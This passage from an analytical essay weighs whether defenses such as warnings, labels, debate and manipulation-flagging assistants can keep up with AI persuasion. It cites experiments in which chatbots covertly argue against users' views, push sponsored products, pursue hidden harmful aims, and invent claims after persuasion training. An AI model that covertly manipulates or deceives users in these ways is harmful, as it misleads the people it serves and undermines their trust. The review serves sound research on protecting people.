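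Political scientists have used frames to test competing persuasion efforts. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes some considerations over others. For example, a limit on urban growth can be presented as protecting green space or as reducing economic opportunities. Most early experiments compared people who saw one frame with people who saw none, and found large effects. Chong and Druckman's *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) argued that this design exaggerates how much framing matters outside the laboratory.

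In "Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies" (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman wrote a strong and a weak frame for each side of two issues, urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally, and showed people different combinations. Competition changed the effects of framing but did not eliminate them. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people saw it, so repetition by one side may do little to overcome a better argument from the other.

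This is a problem for the difference form, in which strong evidence loses its advantage as soon as the other side has any evidence. If strong arguments beat weak ones, rival spending on more messages may cancel out while spending on better messages does not. AI can both write many messages and search for the most effective one.

AI systems that pass information along may strengthen this effect. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) measured how much of each frame survived when AI models relayed political content to one another. A weak argument for urban development scored 0.34 when relayed alone and 0.14 when it competed with other frames, while a strong free-speech argument rose from 0.18 to 0.27. These scores describe what the models passed on, so they don't show whether anyone was persuaded.

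Two recent experiments exposed people to opposing AI persuaders. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half skeptical, to judge factual claims about the disease. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources and answering the participants' questions. In another 448, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random.

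The share of correct judgments rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with two debaters and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with a single adviser. The small average change with a single adviser hid large effects in both directions. About half of the people who started with the right answer gave it up when the adviser argued against it, and about three-quarters of those who started with the wrong answer accepted the right one when the adviser argued for it. People changed their answers less often after hearing two debaters, and their changes were more accurate.

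Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found something similar with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. They tested 507 people on lesser-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, but stayed roughly the same with a single adviser (51.3 percent before, 48.8 percent after). Each question had two possible answers, so 57.6 percent is only modestly better than guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent.

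Accuracy improved, which would not have happened if rival arguments canceled out. The results fit the version of the model in which the truthful side has a small advantage. But the conditions were nearly ideal, because the debaters were equally capable, had equal space and addressed people whose task was to consider both sides.

AI systems that judged the debates did less well. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. A person who relies on a small assistant to weigh both sides might therefore end up worse off than if the assistant had ignored the debate.

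Outside a debate, people often hear one side first and the other later. In the conspiracy experiment, participants whose belief had risen by 13.6 points then talked to a second AI, which rebutted the false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. This is encouraging for defenders, but a real rival would seldom have all of the second AI's advantages. Costello and colleagues had told participants that the first AI misled them, and the second AI replied at once, had the false claims to work from and faced no response.

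### Whether the balance has been stable in the past

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) argues that attack and defense have historically tended to offset each other. He points out that the share of the world's population dying in war shows almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013, although armies went from swords to airstrikes. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but neither hackers nor their targets have gained a decisive advantage. Cheaper genome sequencing has not brought a noticeable rise in biological attacks.

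Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers also have to defend themselves. A country must hold the land it conquers, and hackers need secure computers. A technology that makes attack easier may therefore help each side attack but also leave it more exposed. Rival political campaigns fit this quite well, because each tries to win over new voters while keeping its own.

In a reply titled *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, Cullen O'Keefe objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. The death rate covers the whole world, whereas a balance applies to particular states and territory. Strong defenses can also raise deaths by prolonging wars, as in the First World War. O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Four countries now control about 30 percent of the world's land, and O'Keefe is almost certain that the four most powerful groups of 100,000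 years ago controlled less than 1 percent.

O'Keefe also argues that a temporary advantage can be enough. A conquered people gains little from its conqueror later having to defend itself, and a persuader who wins one election or empties one pensioner's savings account may not care whether defenses improve the following year.

Commenters on Tabarrok's essay raised related problems. Ben Stewart noted that castles favored defenders until cannons made them ineffective, so a flat long-run trend can hide large shifts in the balance. Wei Dai worried that people or AI systems that permanently fix their own values could try to manipulate everyone else's without having to defend their own.

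O'Keefe's criticism of the war data seems right, and it applies to persuasion too. If the number of people who believe false stories stayed the same for a century, the balance might have been stable, or attackers and defenders might have taken turns being ahead. Tabarrok's evidence is also about technological change, not about what happens when both sides invest more in the technology they have.

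### When there is no rival

Persuasion efforts cancel out only if a rival is present, has enough resources and can reach the same audience. Without opposing spending, more investment helps only the persuader. In the difference form, if side 2 spends nothing, side 1's chance of winning rises from 58 percent when it spends 20 to 83 percent at 200 and 99.8 percent at 20,000.

Rival persuasion efforts may not cancel out if one side is poorly equipped. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), 132 ordinary people recruited online shifted others' attitudes by 4.7 percentage points on average, while an AI system shifted them by 8.2 points more. A campaign that relies on volunteers could therefore have as many conversations as an opponent using AI and still lose ground.

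Many attempts at manipulation have no organized opponent. When a fraudster calls a pensioner, nobody else is on the line to say that the caller is lying, and a political party can't answer an argument that a chatbot makes in a private conversation. If a chatbot's developer secretly instructed it to favor one side, the other side might not know there was anything to answer.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this kind of secret persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

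The effect was only 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's views normally vary. One open conversation on the same subject, with people who had used an ordinary chatbot, had an effect of 0.36. In a vote on the policy, secret persuasion would have moved about 1 percent of votes, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, while the open conversation would have moved 21 percent.

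The main obstacle was finding an opportunity to mention basic income. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned it to only a third of the users in the secret-persuasion group. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but the chatbot still never mentioned basic income to 40 percent of the group. A company that wants a larger effect would probably have to persuade openly, which would alert rivals and which Velez and colleagues expect to be easier to regulate and more likely to anger customers.

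This makes secret political persuasion through general-purpose chatbots less worrying than the lack of a rival suggests, at least for a policy that people rarely discuss. It is less reassuring about fraud, because a fraudster has to hide the purpose of a conversation but can openly raise the subject of money without waiting for the victim to do so.

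## Whether a warned and assisted person can resist persuasion

When no rival answers a persuader, people must protect themselves with whatever warnings or tools they have. Even a person who knows how a trick works may fall for it. If this happens often enough, local defense superiority fails and the balance may never shift toward defense.

### When knowing a trick blocks it only part of the time

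The following extension of Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model is not their own. It replaces flaws with persuasive tactics, and a tactic may still work even if the defender knows it. There are N possible tactics, and each unit of effort uncovers one. Both sides search independently with equal effort x. If the defender knows a tactic, it fails a fraction c of the time. The defender knows a share x/N of the attacker's tactics, so the number that can be expected to work is

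x × (1 − c × x/N), for x up to N

When c = 1, this is the original model, in which the attacker ends up with nothing. If N is 50 and c is 0.7, the attacker's success peaks at about 17.9 when each side knows about 36 tactics, and falls only to 15 when both know all 50, so investment eventually helps the defender, but not by much.

The attacker's success peaks at x = N/(2c). If c is 0.5 or less, success keeps rising until there are no tactics left to learn, reaching 25 at c = 0.5 and 35 at c = 0.3. The threshold between OD-scaling and scaling that favors offense throughout is therefore c = 0.5.

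An experiment can give a rough estimate of c. If a persuader shifts unprotected people's beliefs by 10 points and protected people's by 4, the protection blocked 60 percent of the effect, so c is about 0.6. The estimate is rough because experiments usually measure how far beliefs move, whereas c describes how many tactics work. The model also keeps c fixed, although attackers may find ways around a defense.

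### Warnings and training

A few sentences of warning can cut the effect of an AI persuader roughly in half. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, who talked to a chatbot instructed to change their political views. GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy in one experiment, and Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 national issues in the other. Some participants first read a warning that chatbots can sound confident when they are wrong, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

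This warning, sometimes with an added note about which side the chatbot would take, reduced the change in attitudes by 48.1 percent (plausible range 36.8 to 59.5 percent), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The added note made no detectable difference.

A warning helped much less in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep. They secretly picked a fifth of the catalog at random as "sponsored." When a chatbot only listed the sponsored books first, 26.8 percent of participants chose one. When it actively promoted them, 61.2 percent did. Warning people about the promotion and labeling every sponsored book lowered this to 55.5 percent, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

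One possible explanation is that the warning gave shoppers no reason to think the sponsored books were worse, and they weren't, because the researchers had picked them at random. A shopper who distrusts a recommendation also still has to choose a book, whereas someone who distrusts a political chatbot can keep their existing view.

Practice may also help. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), employees received simulated phishing emails for a year, with immediate feedback when they fell for one. Their susceptibility dropped by 52 percent within six to eight months. Other causes may have contributed to the drop, and activity also fell in the summer because many employees were on leave. At least 35.5 percent of the staff fell for an email at some point. New employees made up less than 10 percent of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the successful attacks, so a company has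 to keep training people as its staff changes.

### Labels on messages and videos

Some laws rely on the simpler protection of telling people that AI made what they are looking at. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans. Each read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing.

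Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. Readers who saw the AI label changed their views about as much as readers who saw no label, with an estimated difference of 0.11 points, even though 94.6 percent of those who saw the label believed it. The label is unlikely to have blocked more than about 18 percent of the effect.

This does not mean that the label failed. The messages were honest persuasion, since they relied on evidence and the researchers had corrected their factual errors, and a good argument is no worse because a machine wrote it. Several of the earlier studies that seemed to show labels matter more measured what people thought of a message or its source, not whether it persuaded them. In one study described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people rated an AI adviser as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice.

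Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether warning people that a video is fake stops it from influencing them. In their second experiment, 275 people watched a video of a fictional official in a bar and rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). A deepfake in which he admitted taking a bribe produced an average rating of 2.14, compared with −0.29 when noise covered the incriminating words. Among viewers who had first read that this particular video was fake, the average was 0.62.

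The warning thus removed more than half of the effect, but some of it remained even among people who believed the warning. In the first experiment, 54 percent of the viewers who accepted that the video was fake still relied on what the official said in it to conclude that he was guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the fictional setting may have contributed, since viewers may have judged the official as they would a character in a film. A later study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found that also discrediting the person in the video did not make a similar warning more effective.

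### Assistants that flag manipulation as it happens

The strongest live protection so far resembles the personal defensive AI that Buterin proposes. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about money toward high-risk decisions. For about half of them, an interface began tagging manipulative replies after the chatbot's third message. Users could click a reply to see which words were manipulative, how the tactic worked and what motive it might serve. On a 100-point scale, people without the interface moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's aim, and people with it moved 3.3.

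However, the interface had access to the chatbot's plan for each reply, which a real defender would lack. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the conversation alone, but their AI classifier agreed with the two human judges barely more often than chance, and the judges agreed only moderately with each other. The experiment therefore shows how well people can resist persuasion when they get accurate flags, but leaves open whether anyone can produce such flags without the plan.

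*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier whose only input was the conversation. Its 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that flattered them, favored certain brands and claimed to have personal memories. For some participants, a cartoon dog barked and showed an alert they could dismiss. This group followed 53.7 percent of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7 percent for the group without any protection. For example, half of the unprotected group chose a more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13 percent of the group with alerts.

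The classifier matched the researchers' script about 80 percent of the time, so an imperfect assistant can still be useful. Its task was easier than the one Smith and colleagues attempted, because it had to recognize five fairly distinct kinds of manipulation rather than 17 subtle tactics. Each group had only 30 people.

More demanding protection did not work better. Users who had to type a response to each alert before continuing followed 63 percent of the recommendations, which was not clearly different from the rate with no protection. People who were briefed beforehand followed about 60 percent, also not clearly different from the rate with no protection.

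The alerts that worked did not make people noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80 percent never flagged a manipulative one. Similarly, users in Smith and colleagues' study challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5 percent of their messages and disputed what it said much more often. People can apparently resist manipulation without identifying it, so asking them whether they noticed it may miss the alerts' benefit.

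### Corrections after the fact

Costello and colleagues found in their conspiracy experiment that a correction can remove a false belief completely. This also happened with an ordinary version of GPT-4o, which raised belief by 11.9 points before the correction lowered it by 15.4.

But someone has to provide the correction. In the version without safeguards, participants trusted AI more after the misleading conversation than before, and they rated the misleading AI's arguments stronger than those of an AI that argued against the theories. They would have had little reason to look for a correction if the researchers had not told them about the deception.

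Corrections can also work while a story is still developing. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), researchers recruited people who held conspiratorial views in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump (472 people) and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk (1,042 people). Talking to an AI that argued against these views reduced belief compared with reading a fact sheet or discussing an unrelated topic. One to two months later, some analyses, but not all, found less belief in other conspiracy theories.

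### Which side of one half

The table gives rough values of c from these results, comparing the persuader's effect with and without each protection. In the shopping experiment, the effect is how far the share of sponsored choices exceeds 26.8 percent. For the deepfake, it is how much higher guilt ratings were than in the group that heard only noise.

| Protection | Study | Rough c | Kind of persuasion |
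|---|---|---|---|
| Label saying that AI wrote the message | Gallegos and colleagues | 0 | Honest argument |
| Warning and "Sponsored" labels | Salvi and colleagues | 0.17, possibly 0 | Open promotion |
| Alerts from a classifier | Poonsiriwong and colleagues | 0.25 or more | Manipulation |
| Warning before a political conversation | Orchinik and Rand | 0.48 | One-sided argument |
| Phishing practice with feedback | *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* | 0.52 | Manipulation |
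| Warning that a video is fake | Clark and Lewandowsky | 0.63 | Manipulation |
| Flags from a tool that knows the tactics | Smith and colleagues | 0.78 | Manipulation |
| Immediate correction by a second AI | Costello and colleagues | More than 1 | Manipulation |

The values fall on both sides of the threshold. Protections that identify a specific deception mostly do better than general notices, though the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure that specificity is the reason. Even if c were 0.78, the attacker's success with 50 tactics would peak at about 16 and fall only to 11 by the time both sides knew every tactic.

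Some of these figures may be too low. The political chatbots argued against people's initial views, except when those views were near the middle of the scale. When people answer the same question twice, extreme answers tend to drift toward the middle, which would look like persuasion. If a quarter of the change was drift, the warning blocked 64 percent of the real persuasion rather than 48 percent. Likewise, nobody knows how many participants in the trip-planning study would have made the manipulative chatbot's preferred choices anyway.

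Combining protections might also help. Two independent protections that each block 48 percent would together block 73 percent, well above the threshold. But they may not be independent, since a person who ignores a warning may also ignore an alert.

Attackers who adapt would lower c, but none of these trials let the persuader respond to the protection. Salvi and colleagues did test concealment. When they told the chatbot to hide its intentions, participants' accuracy at identifying the promoted books fell from 17.9 to 9.5 percent, but the share who chose a sponsored book also fell, from 61.2 to 40.7 percent. Hiding reduced the chatbot's influence far more than the warning and labels did. A rule that makes sellers afraid of getting caught might therefore protect shoppers better than a label, even if it leads some sellers to hide their promotion.

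### Better judgment or more suspicion

A high c does not show that people have become better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Suppose someone believes 80 percent of the true claims they hear and 40 percent of the false ones. After a warning, they believe 60 percent of the true claims and 20 percent of the false ones. The warning halved the share of false claims they believe, so c is 0.5. But if they hear 90 true claims and 10 false ones, they now believe two fewer false claims and 18 fewer true ones.

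Psychologists distinguish between discrimination, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, and response bias, a general tendency to accept or reject claims. The warning in this example changed only response bias. A protection that cut belief in false claims to 20 percent but left belief in true ones at 80 percent would have improved discrimination.

This distinction is central to a dispute over inoculation, which exposes people to weakened examples of manipulation to help them recognize real manipulation later. The best-known version is *Bad News*, a browser game in which players spread misinformation themselves. Over a million people have played it. In early studies, players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game, but critics who reanalyzed the data found that in all but two cases players had only become more suspicious of headlines in general.

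Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, followed up one of the exceptions, a study in India. Its participants had all seen one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so the second set may have been easier to judge. Seabrooke and colleagues swapped the two sets for about half of their 150 Indian participants and found no significant change in discrimination or bias.

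Supporters of inoculation have a much larger body of evidence. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos helped people tell misinformation from reliable information without making them more skeptical overall. Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that this analysis comes from the theory's proponents and covers their own experiments. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, one type of inoculation slightly improved people's judgment of false claims against climate action, but not of three other kinds of statement.

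Some improvement therefore seems likely, but its size probably depends on the method and the claims. These studies mostly asked people to judge headlines or short statements, which are easier to resist than a chatbot that can answer objections.

Warnings about deepfakes can also make people discount real videos. Clark and Lewandowsky also showed people a real video of the official's confession. The average guilt rating was 2.18 without a warning and 1.29 when a warning wrongly called the video fake. A general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered the rating to 1.49, even though the reminder did not make viewers more likely to think the video was fake. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, viewers who knew that at least one of five videos was fake had to pick it out. Only 21.6 percent chose the deepfake alone, and nearly half also selected at least one real video.

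There is little evidence on whether warnings and assistance help people tell honest persuasion from dishonest persuasion when the persuader is an AI. Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in general trust in AI after their warning, which is encouraging. But they did not test whether the warning also weakened honest persuasion, such as a chatbot correcting a false belief about vaccines. Smith and colleagues did not include an honest chatbot either, so it is unknown whether their interface would help people accept good advice as well as reject bad advice.

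The clearest improvement came from restricting the persuader. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to increase belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 60 percent, from 11.9 to 4.6 points. Its ability to reduce such beliefs fell by only about 15 percent, from 12.9 to 11.0 points. But this rule protects people only if whoever runs the AI applies it, and a fraudster would not.

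### How quickly protection fades

People can forget warnings and training. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, five experiments with 11,759 people showed that inoculation by text or video can still work after a month, while the effect of games seems to fade faster. Reminders that strengthened people's memory of the lesson restored some of the protection. The American Psychological Association reports in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* that the effect of inoculation lasts at least a week, and three months or more with brief reminders.

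A protection can fade until it falls below the threshold. In a hypothetical case where c starts at 0.7 and halves every two months, it drops below one half after about a month. The defender then has to keep spending to maintain the same level of protection. Live alerts avoid this problem because people don't have to remember anything, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that people learn to ignore warnings they see repeatedly.

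### Long relationships and hidden influence

Most of the trials with AI persuaders measured beliefs or choices immediately after a conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that such designs miss how people's ideas about a chatbot affect what they accept from it. In transcripts of an earlier experiment on conspiracy theories, they found people who dismissed the chatbot as naive, including one who told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows."

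Familiarity could instead help the persuader. Someone who has confided in an AI companion for a year may trust it more than the assistant that warns about it, and may even ask the companion whether the warning is right. The trials cannot show whether c would stay above one half in such a relationship. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues lasted much longer than the trials, but it tested a hidden persuader and gave people no protection.

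When influence is hidden, some targets may also get no warning. Researchers running a trial know which chatbot is trying to persuade and can warn everyone in the protected group, but a defender outside the laboratory first has to find the persuader. Even flags as effective as those in the experiment by Smith and colleagues would fall below the threshold if they reached only half of the targets.

In one respect, the trials may underestimate people's ability to resist persuasion. Smith and colleagues required participants to send at least seven messages, so people who saw that the chatbot was manipulating them had to keep talking to it, when outside the trial they could have ended the conversation.

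## Whether more investment keeps making persuasion stronger

A warning that halves a persuader's effect protects people less if that effect keeps growing. A persuader can try to increase the effect by using a larger AI model, training the model to persuade, putting more information into each conversation or holding more conversations. Researchers have tested all four since 2024, and most of their results show diminishing returns.

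In the main experiments, nobody warned the participants, checked the claims for them or argued the other side. In terms of the contest success function F(A, D), the results therefore show how success changes with attack (A) while defense (D) stays close to zero.

### Larger models

Developers can enlarge a language model by giving it more parameters, the numbers it learns in training. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models of widely varying sizes write 720 messages about ten US policy issues. They surveyed 25,982 Americans, some of whom first read one of the messages. Messages from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points, and each doubling in size added about 0.9 points. Each doubling costs more than the last, so the persuader pays more each time for the same gain.

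Even that gain may run out. The larger models did better mainly because they wrote coherently, stayed on topic and argued for their assigned side. Once the researchers controlled for these basics, size no longer clearly predicted persuasiveness. The largest models already had perfect scores on them, and were not detectably more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters or than human researchers.

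Conversation leaves more room for improvement than a single message does. In the UK AI Security Institute study *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive. However, Argyle (2025) found that interacting with an AI had little more effect than reading a single generic message.

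In the conversations, training with ten times as much computing power added 1.59 points (plausible range 1.07 to 2.13), or about half a point per doubling. Size mattered less than how developers refined their models after initial training. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.19-point gain predicted from training a model with a hundred times the computing power of the largest models then available.

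Newer models have continued to become more persuasive, whatever the cause. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. On an immigration question, conversations with AI raised support by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found no clear difference in persuasiveness between an older model and humans.

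### Training for persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to train for persuasion directly. They used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

This made openly available models 2.32 points more persuasive on average. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, improved from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. But models that had already been through a leading company's training gained only 0.63 points. Teaching the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no clear effect.

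Persuasion training did more to help weak models catch up than to improve the best ones. That is useful to an attacker who cannot get help from the best models. For example, Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories, but an attacker can avoid such refusals by privately training a small model.

These gains probably understate what training can do. The project Barnes imagined would collect over 500 times as many conversations as the reward model learned from. The reward model also only chose among replies the chatbot had already written. A more thorough method is reinforcement learning, in which a model practices repeatedly and training strengthens whatever earns a reward.

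So far, experiments with this method have mostly used AI models as the audience. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small model trained against one AI listener also became better at persuading others, but still trailed the leading models. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for changing the listener's belief. After 100 rounds of training against stubborn listeners, made-up claims in one set of tests rose from about one per exchange to more than six. Nobody knows how well these habits would work on people.

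### More information in each conversation

Adding facts was one of the easiest ways to make a chatbot more persuasive. In the *Levers* study, a chatbot told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points, while one told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.60. Tailoring the argument to the person added only 0.43 points on average. Across the eight strategies tested, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

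More claims also meant more errors. When the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an average combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 9.4 points and make 5.6 claims per conversation, 16 percent of them inaccurate. They estimated that the most persuasive combination would move opinion by 15.9 points and make 22.1 claims, 29.7 percent of them inaccurate, so a listener would hear between six and seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

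The errors seem to be a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A rule requiring accuracy might therefore barely weaken an honest persuader. But if listeners do not penalize errors, a dishonest persuader has no reason to remove them. In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford worries that if facts persuade best, rival political camps may race to find, distort or invent them.

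Newer results complicate the case for information. Chen and colleagues reused the instruction from the *Levers* study and found no overall benefit. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. When GPT-5 chose its own approach, it often urged people to take a concrete step, and conversations with more of this urging tended to produce larger changes. The researchers did not assign that tactic at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

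Information also seems to matter less when the aim is to get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on real petitions with 14,779 UK adults. In the second, a conversation with AI raised the chance of signing by 19.7 percentage points. Concentrating on information about the issue was the least effective of eight methods for getting signatures, at 16.2 points, though it was among the best for changing opinions. A mixture of all the methods did best, at 23.7 points. Even the worst method worked well, so a campaign that wants signatures may gain more by reaching more people than by refining its message.

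### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested whether human skill and preparation could make up for AI's advantages. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again.

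The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues they thought they could argue best, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
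|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practice against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterward they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance. No individual's estimated effect reached the AI's average, before or after coaching.

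The AI models also differed in how persuasive they were, and age did not fully explain the differences. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462* that two Claude Opus models persuaded best. GPT-4o, first released in 2024, was in the group behind them, along with the much newer GPT-5.4.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, more than three times the 6.6 pence from talking to a canvasser. The stake was small, so the result may not carry over to large gifts.

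Most of these effects faded. A median of ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When the donors got a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

### What happened when the AI slowed down

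The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took under a second. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers limited some of the AI's replies to about the debaters' length and speed. With those limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a plausible range from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better.

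The natural explanation is throughput, the amount of information a persuader can deliver in a given time. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Participants also felt they learned less from the restricted AI and that its arguments were weaker. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims closely tracked persuasiveness.

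But the number of claims does not fully explain persuasiveness. The reported increase after coaching implies that the debaters went from about three claims per conversation to between four and five. They were then as persuasive as an AI that made about 12, so each of their claims may have been more persuasive, or something else in their messages may have persuaded people. The restriction also changed length and speed together, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. The petition results also suggest that throughput may not explain the AI's success at fundraising.

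If throughput is the main advantage, it has diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, and persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. If that pattern continued, adding another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims in total.

An AI conversation with 37 claims contains about 1,900 words, which takes about eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. At the same density, 114 claims would take almost 25 minutes. The AI can write that much almost instantly, but many people would stop reading, and faster computers would not change that.

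### More conversations

Reaching new people is not subject to the same limit, so returns would fall only as the remaining people became harder to reach or persuade.

But reaching people costs money. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, including the cost of reaching people, and $100 by traditional methods. A campaign with $1 million would then persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. That could decide a close election, but the improvement is much smaller than the fall in the cost of writing messages.

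Another way to invest more is to talk to the same person repeatedly, but nobody has tested this well. In the *Levers* study, around 40 percent of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If each conversation adds 10 points and 40 percent of the total survives each month, one conversation a month would raise the total until it leveled off at about 17 points. With four a month it could approach 49, but only if the fourth conversation were as persuasive as the first, which seems unlikely once the person has heard the best arguments.

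The closest real test found no benefit from repetition. In the eight-week experiment on secret persuasion, Velez and colleagues used people's earlier chats to predict how often the chatbot would be able to bring up basic income. The third of users with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys showed no growing effect either.

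However, the chatbot typically devoted only 54 words to basic income in a conversation where it came up, compared with 212 words in the single open conversation that worked much better. Users noticed even this mild persuasion. They rated the chatbot as more biased than other users did and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Pushing harder would have risked driving them away, which is a problem for a persuader who needs repeated conversations.

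### Who could keep up with the volume

An unaided person would need about three hours to check 37 claims at five minutes each. People are also poor at telling which claims need checking. In the contest with expert persuaders, whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

A defensive AI could keep up. The automated checker described earlier costs 0.4 cents a claim, so checking all 37 claims would cost about 15 cents. But the user would still have to read the results, and a long reply to every claim would use up the same limited attention that the persuader is using.

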